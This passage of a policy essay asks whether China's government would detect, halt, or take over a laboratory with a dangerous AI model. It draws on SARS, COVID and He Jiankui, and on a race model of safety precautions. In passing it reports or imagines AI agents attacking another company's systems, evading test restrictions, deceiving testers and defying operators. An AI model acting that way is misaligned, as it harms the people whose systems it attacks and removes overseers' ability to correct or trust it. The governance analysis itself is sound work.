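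The figures for earlier action depend on the measures working just as well at the earlier date. That is plausible for action one week earlier. Three weeks before the Wuhan lockdown was 2 January, when the authorities had not yet published the virus's genome and doctors had no widely available test. Isolating the right people would have been much harder, and the public might not have accepted a lockdown after a few dozen known cases. The 95% estimate is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to what a well-informed government would have achieved.

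If acting a week earlier would have cut cases by two-thirds, cases were doubling roughly every four and a half days. There is no comparable figure for AI incidents, and many would not grow this way. But if an agent copied itself to new computers or found new victims at a steady rate, the same arithmetic would apply, possibly with a doubling time of hours.

### Once the leadership had decided

The Chinese response was very different once the leadership had decided to act. In 2003 the State Council sent inspectors to 26 provinces to look for unreported SARS cases. By early May the authorities had dismissed or penalised more than 120 officials and quarantined 18,000 people in Beijing. The World Health Organization lifted its warning against travel to the city on 24 June, less than ten weeks after the Standing Committee's meeting.

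In 2020 the authorities placed an estimated 760 million people under some form of lockdown, according to Good Authority. Before the emergency response began on 23 January, each infected person passed the virus to about three others. *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days* estimated that this average fell to 0.04 once the measures were in place everywhere. China reported 4,791 deaths by the end of the year, or 3.2 per million people, according to *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*. The true toll may have been higher, since these figures came through the same hierarchy that had undercounted cases in January. Even so, China had almost certainly stopped the first wave by spring.

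Democracies also lost time, even though they had much better information by then. A free press can make a danger public, but a government may still not act until the danger arrives. German states began closing schools on 12 March, according to *Policy disparities in response to the first wave of COVID-19*, seven weeks after the lockdown of Wuhan had made the danger obvious. Writing about SARS, Yanzhong Huang similarly notes that Canada struggled to control the disease too, and that officials anywhere may hesitate to damage the economy.

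### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. He had altered the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had begun organising the project in 2016 and recruiting couples in March 2017. Investigators in Guangdong later found that he had used a forged ethics review and deliberately avoided supervision. Members of his team knew what he was doing, and several scientists in the United States had heard about his plans. Yet the national authorities appear to have learned of the project at about the same time as the public, after the twins' mother had given birth.

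They then acted quickly. The health commission ordered an investigation the day after journalists revealed the project, and the science ministry suspended the work of those involved that week. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China later made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo.

In some ways this case is closer to AI than the two epidemics are. A small, skilled team did something dangerous in private, and no local government had an outbreak to hide. The state could have stopped He at any point in those two years, but only if someone who knew had told an official who understood. The severe punishment may have deterred other scientists from copying him, but it could also make someone who has already broken the rules more determined to hide it.

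### What carries over to AI

An AI warning would have to pass through fewer officials to reach the leadership than one from Wuhan's doctors did. The doctors worked in many hospitals under several layers of local government, whereas China has perhaps a dozen AI developers near the frontier, and Labenz says regulators already speak to them every week. Senior leaders have also met some of the founders. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and was among the entrepreneurs who met Xi the following month. A founder with a serious problem might be able to telephone a minister directly.

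A warning is much less likely to reach the leadership in time if many people have to pass it on. Suppose each person passes a warning on promptly 80% of the time, independently of the others. A warning would then get through promptly about 26% of the time if six people had to pass it on, compared with 64% if only two did.

But a founder is in much the same position as the officials in Wuhan. He answers for what happens in his company, he may lose it if the news is bad, and he usually knows more about the problem than the person he is reporting to. He can use his personal access to play down an incident as well as to report it. He also cannot report a problem that his staff have hidden from him or failed to notice.

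An AI crisis would probably also have fewer independent witnesses than the Wuhan outbreak did. Sick people in Wuhan went to different hospitals, laboratories in three cities sequenced the virus, and travellers carried it to Thailand and Japan, where doctors with no reason to protect Wuhan's officials identified it. Yang credits these outside signals with helping to correct Beijing's view. A model that misbehaves inside a company leaves traces on that company's computers, and only a few employees may be able to read them.

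Secrecy could make this worse. Some of DeepSeek's work reportedly may count as a state secret. If a company's work does, an engineer who describes a dangerous model to an outside expert or a colleague at another laboratory may be committing an offence. If engineers stay silent as a result, a rival laboratory might make the same mistake a month later, just as secrecy left Beijing's doctors to treat SARS without knowing what Guangdong had learned.

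Speed is probably the greatest difference between the Wuhan outbreak and an AI crisis. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days. In Wuhan, even the quickest stage, from the senior doctor's seven patients to the leak that alerted Beijing, took three days, and the decision to act took another three weeks. Some AI dangers would develop more slowly. If a model deceived its testers more often with each month of training, people would have time to report it, and a government that learned of it could halt one company far more easily than it could lock down a city. The Chinese system seems best suited to these slower dangers, provided that someone reports them accurately.

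### Reporting by staff at AI companies

An employee whose managers ignore a problem would need another way to raise it. China has no publicly known confidential channel specifically for AI developers' staff to report severe risks, but it does have general ones. Article 14 of the Cybersecurity Law allows anyone to report conduct that endangers network security to the CAC, the telecommunications authorities or the police. The department that receives the report must keep the person's identity confidential and protect their lawful rights. The 2023 generative AI rules also allow users to complain about services that break the law.

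These provisions give an AI engineer limited protection. An agent that breaks into another company's computers clearly endangers network security, but a model that could help someone make a pathogen may not. Article 14 doesn't set out what an employee can do if the company dismisses them, and a promise of confidentiality protects them less when only five people could have known about the problem. The new health laws specifically protect people who report a suspected outbreak, but there is no equivalent for someone who suspects that a model is out of control.

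Companies have their own reporting duties. Under CAC rules in force since November 2025, an ordinary network operator must report a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident to provincial regulators within four hours. The health authorities once claimed the same interval for disease reports, and both systems depend on someone deciding that an incident must be reported. A company could reasonably conclude that it does not have to report an agent that evades restrictions on the company's own test computers and causes no damage to anyone else.

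California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, goes further. It forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. China could copy these provisions fairly easily, and might gain more from them than California does because its press is less able to investigate. In the six-person example above, adding a separate confidential channel that worked 30% of the time would raise the chance of a warning getting through from 26% to about 48%.

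Such a channel would still need people who can recognise a danger and report it. The doctors in Wuhan recognised the danger because they treated the patients and knew what ordinary pneumonia looked like. The closest equivalent at an AI company is the staff who test models and read their logs, so a developer that employs few of them will have few potential whistleblowers.

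## Whether Beijing would choose to stop

Suppose a warning does get through, and Xi Jinping and his colleagues learn that a Chinese laboratory has trained a model its own staff cannot control. They could almost certainly have it switched off, but the fourth premise also requires that they want to. They have good reasons to fear such a model, but they also want China to catch up with the United States in AI. A laboratory capable of training a dangerous model would probably be one they are counting on to close that gap.

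### Reasons to expect restraint

Xi's public statements on AI risk have become more specific since 2025. In April 2025 he called for risk monitoring at the Politburo's first session on AI since 2018. But according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, a translation of the official summary, he put more emphasis on achieving superiority in AI and improving domestic chips and software. On 30 January 2026 he addressed another session, on future industries, which CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) translates. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that he warned there about loss of control over new technologies in general.

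Xi applied the phrase to AI on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He urged governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to keep AI under human control at all times (Xi, 2026). Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI.

However, she thinks he may not have meant what AI safety researchers mean by "control". In Chinese policy, the term can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech seemed to include preserving human judgement and power in its meaning. The ambiguity matters more if a model is obediently helping a user make a pathogen than if it is defying its operators, because officials would consider a defiant model out of control under almost any of these definitions.

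Beijing's attitude to AI risk has still changed considerably since 2024. That year American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland for their first dedicated talks on AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, citing four people who attended, that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes the shift to China's technical progress. She writes in the DigiChina forum that Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as they approached the frontier. She leaves open whether the new attitude is opportunistic.

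MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements by other officials. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

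Some of China's most senior AI scientists go further. Andrew Yao warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, and called for attention to existential risks. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. He also signed an open letter that year calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026 he said there was no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out a catastrophe.

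MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, and it selected statements that suggest Beijing would cooperate. But Yao and Zeng both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which advises the government, so leaders who asked for expert advice on a dangerous model would probably hear from somebody who took the danger seriously. They would also hear from the planning agency and the industry ministry, which have growth targets to meet.

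The party's dislike of anything it doesn't control may be a stronger motive to stop than any scientist's advice. Its officials already see AI as a possible political threat. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the state security minister listed danger to the regime among six main risks in September. Leaders who worry about what chatbots tell the public would presumably worry more about an agent that ignored its instructions.

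### Growth and rivalry

In the same July speech, Xi praised AI Plus, the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy, and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability. The State Council's plan for the programme, published in August 2025, aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The party's proposals for the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

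China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $170 billion) in 2025, according to official figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). Halting a widely used model will become more expensive as more factories and offices rely on AI agents. Stopping an unreleased model would cost less now because it has no customers yet, but its developer and investors may be counting on it for next year's products.

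The state is also an investor and a customer, as Huang pointed out. It has put money into chips, models and consumer products, so a halt could reduce the value of its investments and interrupt services its offices use. Unlike a private investor, the party cannot sell its shares and leave the public to bear most of the harm from a disaster. Its financial interest therefore makes it reluctant to order a halt on weak evidence, but that reluctance weakens once the danger is plain.

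Rivalry with the United States is probably the greater obstacle. Fortune (2026) notes that American restrictions have kept China from some of the most advanced technology and spurred it to develop its own. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". If AI soon helps build better AI, they may also fear that a small American lead will become permanent.

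### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how such rivalry affects caution. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

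A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. µ measures how much ability counts compared with risk-taking, so a team gains little by skimping on safety when µ is large.

In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain and the cost are equal:

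s = µ/(en), and the chance of disaster = 1 − µ/(en)

This applies when µ is smaller than en. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety. The table shows the results when µ is 1. The numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% |

The first and third rows show what central control could achieve. If Beijing and Washington each coordinated their own developers so that none had to cut corners to beat a domestic rival, five teams could become two and the risk would fall from 80% to 50%. A country with no foreign rival could go further and leave only one team, which would choose complete safety because it would have nobody to lose to. Beijing cannot do this alone, because it has no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic.

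Even the fall to 50% depends on enmity staying the same. The chance of disaster depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so five companies with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two states with an enmity of 1. Alibaba's managers presumably mind losing to DeepSeek less than party leaders mind losing to the United States. If so, replacing several commercial rivals with two national ones could remove much of the benefit of having fewer teams. Better relations between the two governments would help more, since halving their enmity cuts the risk in this example from 50% to zero.

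The model fits some parts of Chinese policy poorly. It assumes a single finish line, whereas AI Plus mostly aims to get AI widely used, and a second-best AI system is still useful in a factory. Teams in the model also choose their precautions once and cannot stop when they discover a problem. The model is therefore better at explaining why a laboratory might enter a crisis with few precautions than at predicting what leaders would do once the crisis had begun.

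### Whether being behind makes stopping cheaper

Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, says the United States has a clear lead in advanced chips, large computing facilities and the most expensive model development, and calls China its "closest and most comprehensive competitor". Being second could make a halt easier for Beijing to accept, because China would not be giving up a lead and could later learn from what had worked for others. It could also make a halt harder to accept if leaders thought they might never catch up.

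Armstrong and colleagues' results could support or weaken the case that Beijing would stop, depending on what each side knows. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader wins, and it takes fewer precautions the smaller its lead. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 produces a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.8 produces 0.8. The second team gains nothing by taking further risks, so it would lose little by halting.

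If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has more reason to take risks. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.2 is much less careful than one with 0.8. Chinese leaders are probably somewhere between knowing only their own capability and knowing every team's, since they can test the American models on sale but cannot see those still in development.

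Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. Stopping may be hardest from that position, because a country far behind has little to lose by waiting and one far ahead has room to delay. If Lu is right, the progress that made Chinese leaders take loss of control seriously has also made it harder for them to act on that concern.

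### The response to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 three American AI leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, called for companies to moderate the pace of frontier development. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the state newspaper China Daily called the proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and likened them to a club that drafted its rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance.

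The complaint about dominance has some force, because the Americans would stay ahead if every developer slowed equally. The complaint about exclusion is weaker. ANI reported that Amodei's proposal included global cooperation, though as a later step than coordination within the industry. Neither complaint depends on AI being safe, so officials could make both and still believe that a particular model was dangerous.

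Later that month, a China Daily opinion piece, *Silicon Valley risks spurring AI on with no rein in sight* (2026), was much more favourable to stopping. In it, Li Yang described OpenAI's decision to pause training as an admission that "capability without control is not progress". He argued that investors reward speed while safety work delays releases, and that large companies might write rules their smaller rivals could not afford to follow. The article shows that a state newspaper can present a halt as responsible when an American company orders it. But state media readily criticise American companies, so it does not show that they would welcome a pause at DeepSeek.

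Beijing also had no assurance that the American government would slow down. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Chinese slowdown would therefore have depended on promises from three competing American companies.

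### The US–China dialogue

The two governments were already talking about AI when Beijing rejected the slowdown. They had discussed reviving an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, and the Los Angeles Times attributes those discussions to alarm on both sides about Anthropic's Mythos model. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of the latest trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

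Trump and Xi went further when they met in Washington that week, agreeing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

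US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, it was still unclear what would count as an incident and who would answer a call, two questions an investor raised in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the channel for reporting incidents would probably cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country could also trigger a report. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

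Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had tightened its controls on AI chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's more general account, in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account includes a commitment by either government to stop training a model, or suggests that Beijing had changed its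 mind about a general slowdown. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

A working channel could make it easier for Beijing to halt development. American officials might pass on evidence of a danger that a Chinese company had played down, much as doctors in Thailand and Japan helped to correct Beijing's view of the Wuhan outbreak. If the same flaw affected models in both countries, Chinese leaders could also ask Washington to stop its own developers at the same time. But officials may hesitate to send a report that might reveal to a rival how capable a model is or where it is vulnerable. Armstrong and colleagues also found that sharing information about capability can increase the risk. In their example with two teams and an enmity of 1, the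 chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team learns the other's capability.

### Halting one system

Beijing's rejection of a general slowdown is weak evidence about what it would do with a single dangerous model. A slowdown would apply to many companies indefinitely, and China would benefit fully only if the United States slowed down too. A halt at one laboratory might last a few weeks, and other Chinese developers could keep working. If the model threatened Chinese hospitals or power grids, China would benefit from stopping it whatever the United States did.

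Halting every Chinese developer can do much more expected harm than halting one. Suppose leaders rate a disaster at 100 units of harm and a month's halt at one laboratory at 1. If the halt would certainly prevent the disaster, it is worth ordering once they think the disaster is more than 1% likely. Now suppose the halt must cover every Chinese developer, and leaders see a one-in-four chance that it will give the United States a lasting lead, which they rate at 50. Even if the direct harm is still only 1, the total expected harm is 13.5, so they need to think the disaster is more than 13.5% likely. After reading a founder's cautious report, they might put the danger at 5%, which would be enough to justify stopping one company but not all of them.

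Governments do treat the two questions separately. Washington restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, but three months later Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails. The Chinese government likewise kept promoting AI throughout the 2023 chatbot delay, though that delay held back public launches rather than training.

The distinction is less clear if the dangerous model is the best in the country, because halting it could set China back almost as much as a general slowdown would. It is also less clear if the danger comes from a training method that every developer uses, because stopping one company would leave the same problem in the others. In both cases, the leadership might ask for more evidence before acting, and the company's managers would have a strong incentive to question the danger.

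An informed leadership would probably still halt a model that was plainly out of control and causing harm in China. It would be much less likely to do so on ambiguous test results during a close race. It might then choose a milder step, such as suspending the public service while engineers kept working with the model inside the company. If the model had misbehaved only on the company's own computers, as in the second test case, suspending the public service would leave it running in the one place where it had proved dangerous.

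## Seizing or redirecting a laboratory for state purposes

The party-state could keep a dangerous model running and put its own people in charge instead of switching it off. The argument for substitution then holds only if its fifth premise is true, that officials would use the laboratory more safely than its managers did. Whether they would depends largely on why they took it over.

### Steering, redirection and seizure

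A state can control a laboratory to different degrees, and each leaves the safety staff in a different position:

- Under steering, the managers still run the laboratory, and officials influence their decisions from outside, for example through licences and contracts. The safety team keeps working for the company.
- Under redirection, officials give the laboratory a task of their own or move some of its researchers and chips to a state project. The shareholders still own the company, but its safety team may have no say over the new work.
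- Under seizure, the state takes ownership or formal control of the company and its models. Officials then decide whether there is a safety team at all.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with measures such as equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts and export controls, rather than with a seizure. A government can move from one of these measures to the next without announcing it.

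According to The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay on nationalisation, Beijing is likely to steer laboratories before seizing them, because it has many ways to influence them and because state ownership could damage them. Officials who can compel a laboratory to cooperate still cannot compel it to do good research. Frontier developers depend on elite engineers, open research networks, paying customers and the freedom to experiment. A nationalised laboratory might lose its best researchers, work more slowly and answer mainly to bureaucrats. It could then fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

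The essay cites signs that Beijing understands this. Official documents stress talent, pay reform and support for private firms, and a 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy. The body that supervises the largest state-owned companies is pressing them to invest in computing power and support open-source work. Private developers can use these resources without becoming state-owned.

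The Cairo Review focuses mainly on competitiveness here, but losing researchers would also affect safety. If only ten people understand how a model misbehaves, losing four of them could harm safety more than any new rule from officials would help. The authorities can stop staff from going abroad, as they reportedly have at DeepSeek, but they cannot make unwilling researchers share their suspicions about a model.

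### Reasons for a takeover

The essay gives five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures. Most are easy to classify by motive, though the essay does not do so.

| Condition | Main concern |
|---|---|
| One laboratory or model becomes indispensable while resisting state guidance, especially on military, security or social matters | Obedience |
| A major incident occurs, such as serious cyber misuse, help with biological weapons, mass unrest or politically sensitive information beyond regulators' control | Safety and political control |
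| China faces war, an acute crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten its access to computing power | War and rivalry |
| American or allied laboratories cross a dangerous capability threshold while China depends on private firms with other priorities | Rivalry |
| Leading laboratories rely on offshore computing, foreign cloud services or foreign capital in ways Beijing cannot accept | Foreign dependence |

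Of the five conditions, only the one about a major incident concerns safety, and it covers both help with biological weapons and information the party dislikes. The essay suggests that the most important condition may be an American breakthrough. If officials took over a laboratory because such a breakthrough had left China behind, their first instruction would probably be to go faster. They would have a much better reason to repair the safeguards after a biological incident.

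These conditions are one essay's forecast, not Chinese policy, and they are not equally likely. A serious cyber incident may well come before a war over Taiwan. The essay predicts that Beijing would begin with measures such as tighter licensing, direct instructions and mandatory government access to the laboratory. Even if rivalry drove the takeover, that access could improve safety in one respect, because officials could see how the company uses unreleased models, which the filing regime does not show them.

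### Safety and security in one word

Leaders can justify unusual measures by presenting a problem as a matter of security. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call this securitization. Someone with authority claims that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as a state or a people. The claim is only an attempt at securitization until an audience accepts it. Leaders can then take emergency measures that normal politics would not allow, such as secrecy or suspending ordinary rules.

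Securitization theory does not establish whether the threat is real. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to return issues to normal politics, where people can bargain and object. That preference is hard to apply to an AI crisis, because an order to stop would also be an emergency measure. Securitization would make a halt easier if Chinese leaders believed that an uncontrollable model endangered the country's survival, but it would justify secrecy and a faster programme if they believed the danger was American superiority.

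The party needs officials, managers and researchers to carry out the measures, though it does not need voters to accept such a claim. State media have already prepared these groups somewhat. In June, People's Daily's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) described AI as a key variable affecting national security.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it easy to move between the two ideas. It appears in the Chinese names of the Ministry of State Security and of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. In December, People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) quoted Xi's call in Shanghai to ensure that AI is *anquan* and controllable, where *anquan* could equally well be translated as "safe" or "secure".

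An order to improve a laboratory's *anquan* could therefore bring in censors, counter-espionage officers or experts on loss of control. Chinese readers can usually tell from the context which meaning applies, and TC260 uses the same word while discussing loss of control precisely. Officials' actions at a laboratory will depend more on which dangers their own organisation puts first than on the word.

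### The state security minister's list

Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, published his views on AI on 13 September 2026 in China Cyberspace, a magazine managed by the CAC. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces the six risks he listed. TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that the CAC official Wang Lihong had listed five less than two weeks earlier.

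| Place in the list | Chen, Ministry of State Security | Wang, CAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threats to political security | Technical weaknesses that are hard to eliminate |
| 2 | More powerful cyberattacks | Leaps in capability, with a risk of extreme loss of control |
| 3 | Espionage and leaks | Risks that change as applications evolve |
| 4 | Foreign monopolies and technology controls | Misuse and abuse |
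| 5 | Strain on social governance | Technological hegemony |
| 6 | Changes in warfare | |

Wang lists loss of control second, while Chen has no heading for it. Chen mostly describes dangerous people and governments. Under political security, he notes that AI products in China had more than 500 million users by June, and warns that hostile forces are using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up antagonism. His section on espionage covers foreign intelligence agencies and Chinese users who give sensitive data to foreign AI products. It also mentions the AI agent OpenClaw, because outsiders could remotely take over its permissions on a user's device.

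Chen comes closest to describing a problem within the technology itself under social governance, where he mentions opaque algorithms, poisoned training data and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for automated decisions. He does not call his list a ranking, but as a security minister he probably put political security first deliberately. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, concludes that he sees AI risk mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

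Chen's priorities resemble his ministry's usual work. China Leadership Monitor describes counter-espionage and related "political security" tasks as prominent features of Chinese governance under Xi. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) summarises a list of threats to China that Chen published in April. The list began with foreign-backed subversion and included espionage and competition between the great powers over technology. In September he applied much the same concerns to AI.

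The minister's essay matters for the fifth premise because Beijing might well ask the security services to guard or help run a laboratory it had taken over. They would know how to look for spies and leaks, but might have little idea what to do about a model that deceived its testers. One minister's essay does not show what the whole leadership thinks, however, and Wang's list shows that another part of the state takes loss of control seriously.

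Some of Chen's remedies could still help. According to Lianhe Zaobao, he puts the party's overall leadership first, but he also calls for a platform to supervise AI security, earlier warning of risks and regular guidance for companies. If the platform covered models that companies use internally, it could fill one of the largest gaps in the state's knowledge. Chen also wants more research on chips, development frameworks and other core technologies. In the English translation in Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". An earlier essay by Chen, *全面贯彻总体国家安全观*, similarly presents technological self-reliance as a way to strengthen national security. If the state took control of a laboratory on security grounds, it might therefore order the laboratory to guard its model closely and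 to build a better one.

### What a single project could gain

The case for a centralised project rests on the advantages of replacing several developers with one, and does not require security officials to become experts in AI. Domestic rivals would no longer have to cut corners to beat each other, although the race with the United States would continue. Researchers who had worked for different companies could compare what they knew about dangerous behaviour, and nobody would have to persuade investors to accept a delay.

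A state could also protect the weights better. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government help. Merging the laboratories into a single project would also leave fewer places to guard. If five laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 41%, compared with 10% for a single project with the same protection. The real gain would probably be smaller, because spies would concentrate on a project that held the country's best model.

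A secret state project would presumably not publish its weights either. That would be a considerable advantage in China, where many leading developers release theirs. It would largely prevent the third test case, since outsiders would have no weights to download and modify.

Hastings-Woodhouse examines a hypothetical AI project run by the American government, without taking a position on whether there should be one. She warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving AI to private companies, and proposes seven safety features to reduce the risk. Three concern diplomacy with rivals, ways to verify international agreements, and limits on using AI to speed up AI research. The other four concern the project's internal governance, and China could copy some of these four more easily than others.

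The first is a system for passing warnings upwards. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased the computing power behind a model by a set amount, and whenever the model showed a capability on an agreed list. Urgent reports would go to the project's leaders, auditors and risk monitors. Hastings-Woodhouse's example is CRITIC, which the United States set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A Chinese project with a direct line to the Politburo Standing Committee could probably speed up warnings in the same way, and would avoid the layers of local government that delayed the warning from Wuhan.

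The plan for pausing the project would let both leaders and technical staff order an emergency stop. The project would continue past set points only if staff presented evidence that it was safe. China could adopt these rules without changing its political system. Their value would depend on whether junior engineers dared to order a stop, and on how the first one to do so wrongly was treated.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants auditors, and a team that estimates the risks independently of the people who manage them. The party has long sent inspectors into its own organisations, but here it would need inspectors who understood AI, and many of the best candidates might already work on the project.

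A board of technical experts with binding authority would be the hardest feature to reproduce in China. Congress would give the American board the legal power to reject a new training run or refuse a model wider permissions. China's legislature could pass a similar law, but the party leads both the legislature and the courts, and neither could protect a board that refused an order from the general secretary. The channel for dissent that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends has the same problem. It would have to resolve complaints as well as record them, with a representative speaking for each complainant to protect their anonymity, but somebody above the project would still have to enforce the result.

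### Secrecy and military demand

A secret project would lose most of its outside testers. Researchers in Singapore and at the UK AI Security Institute found worrying behaviour in Chinese models because they could obtain them. They could not examine a model kept only in a closed facility, and even CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory would need permission to enter. Foreign laboratories that found a flaw in a similar system could no longer warn the Chinese developer, because they would not know its system existed.

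A government may want the capabilities that a safety team would try to restrict. A company has little use for a model that can attack a power grid, but an army or an intelligence service may see it as a weapon. The Cairo Review refers to reports that the US National Security Agency used Anthropic's Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. A state that wanted such an ability would have a reason to preserve it and control who could use it. Those controls could prevent misuse by criminals, but they would not make the model more reliable.

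Redirecting a laboratory for state purposes can lead to conflict with the developer, as it has in the United States. Anthropic supplied models to the government but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected in early 2026, and The Cairo Review describes the dispute as one over who sets the limits. A Chinese company would find it much harder to keep refusing, and if the state took it over, its objections might never become public.

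It is unclear how much Chinese laboratories already work for the military. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that they are deeply involved in China's military-industrial complex, and contrasts them with American companies whose models the Pentagon and intelligence agencies use. In January 2025, however, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, now Z.ai, saying it had helped China's military to modernise. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. That June, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations, but offered little public evidence.

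Military use of a model does not show that its developer cooperated. In 2024, researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army described a military chatbot they had built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, whose terms prohibited military use. The army could use open models from DeepSeek or Alibaba in the same way, without further help from either company. Contracts to train a model for the military, or company engineers working inside a military unit, would be better evidence of involvement.

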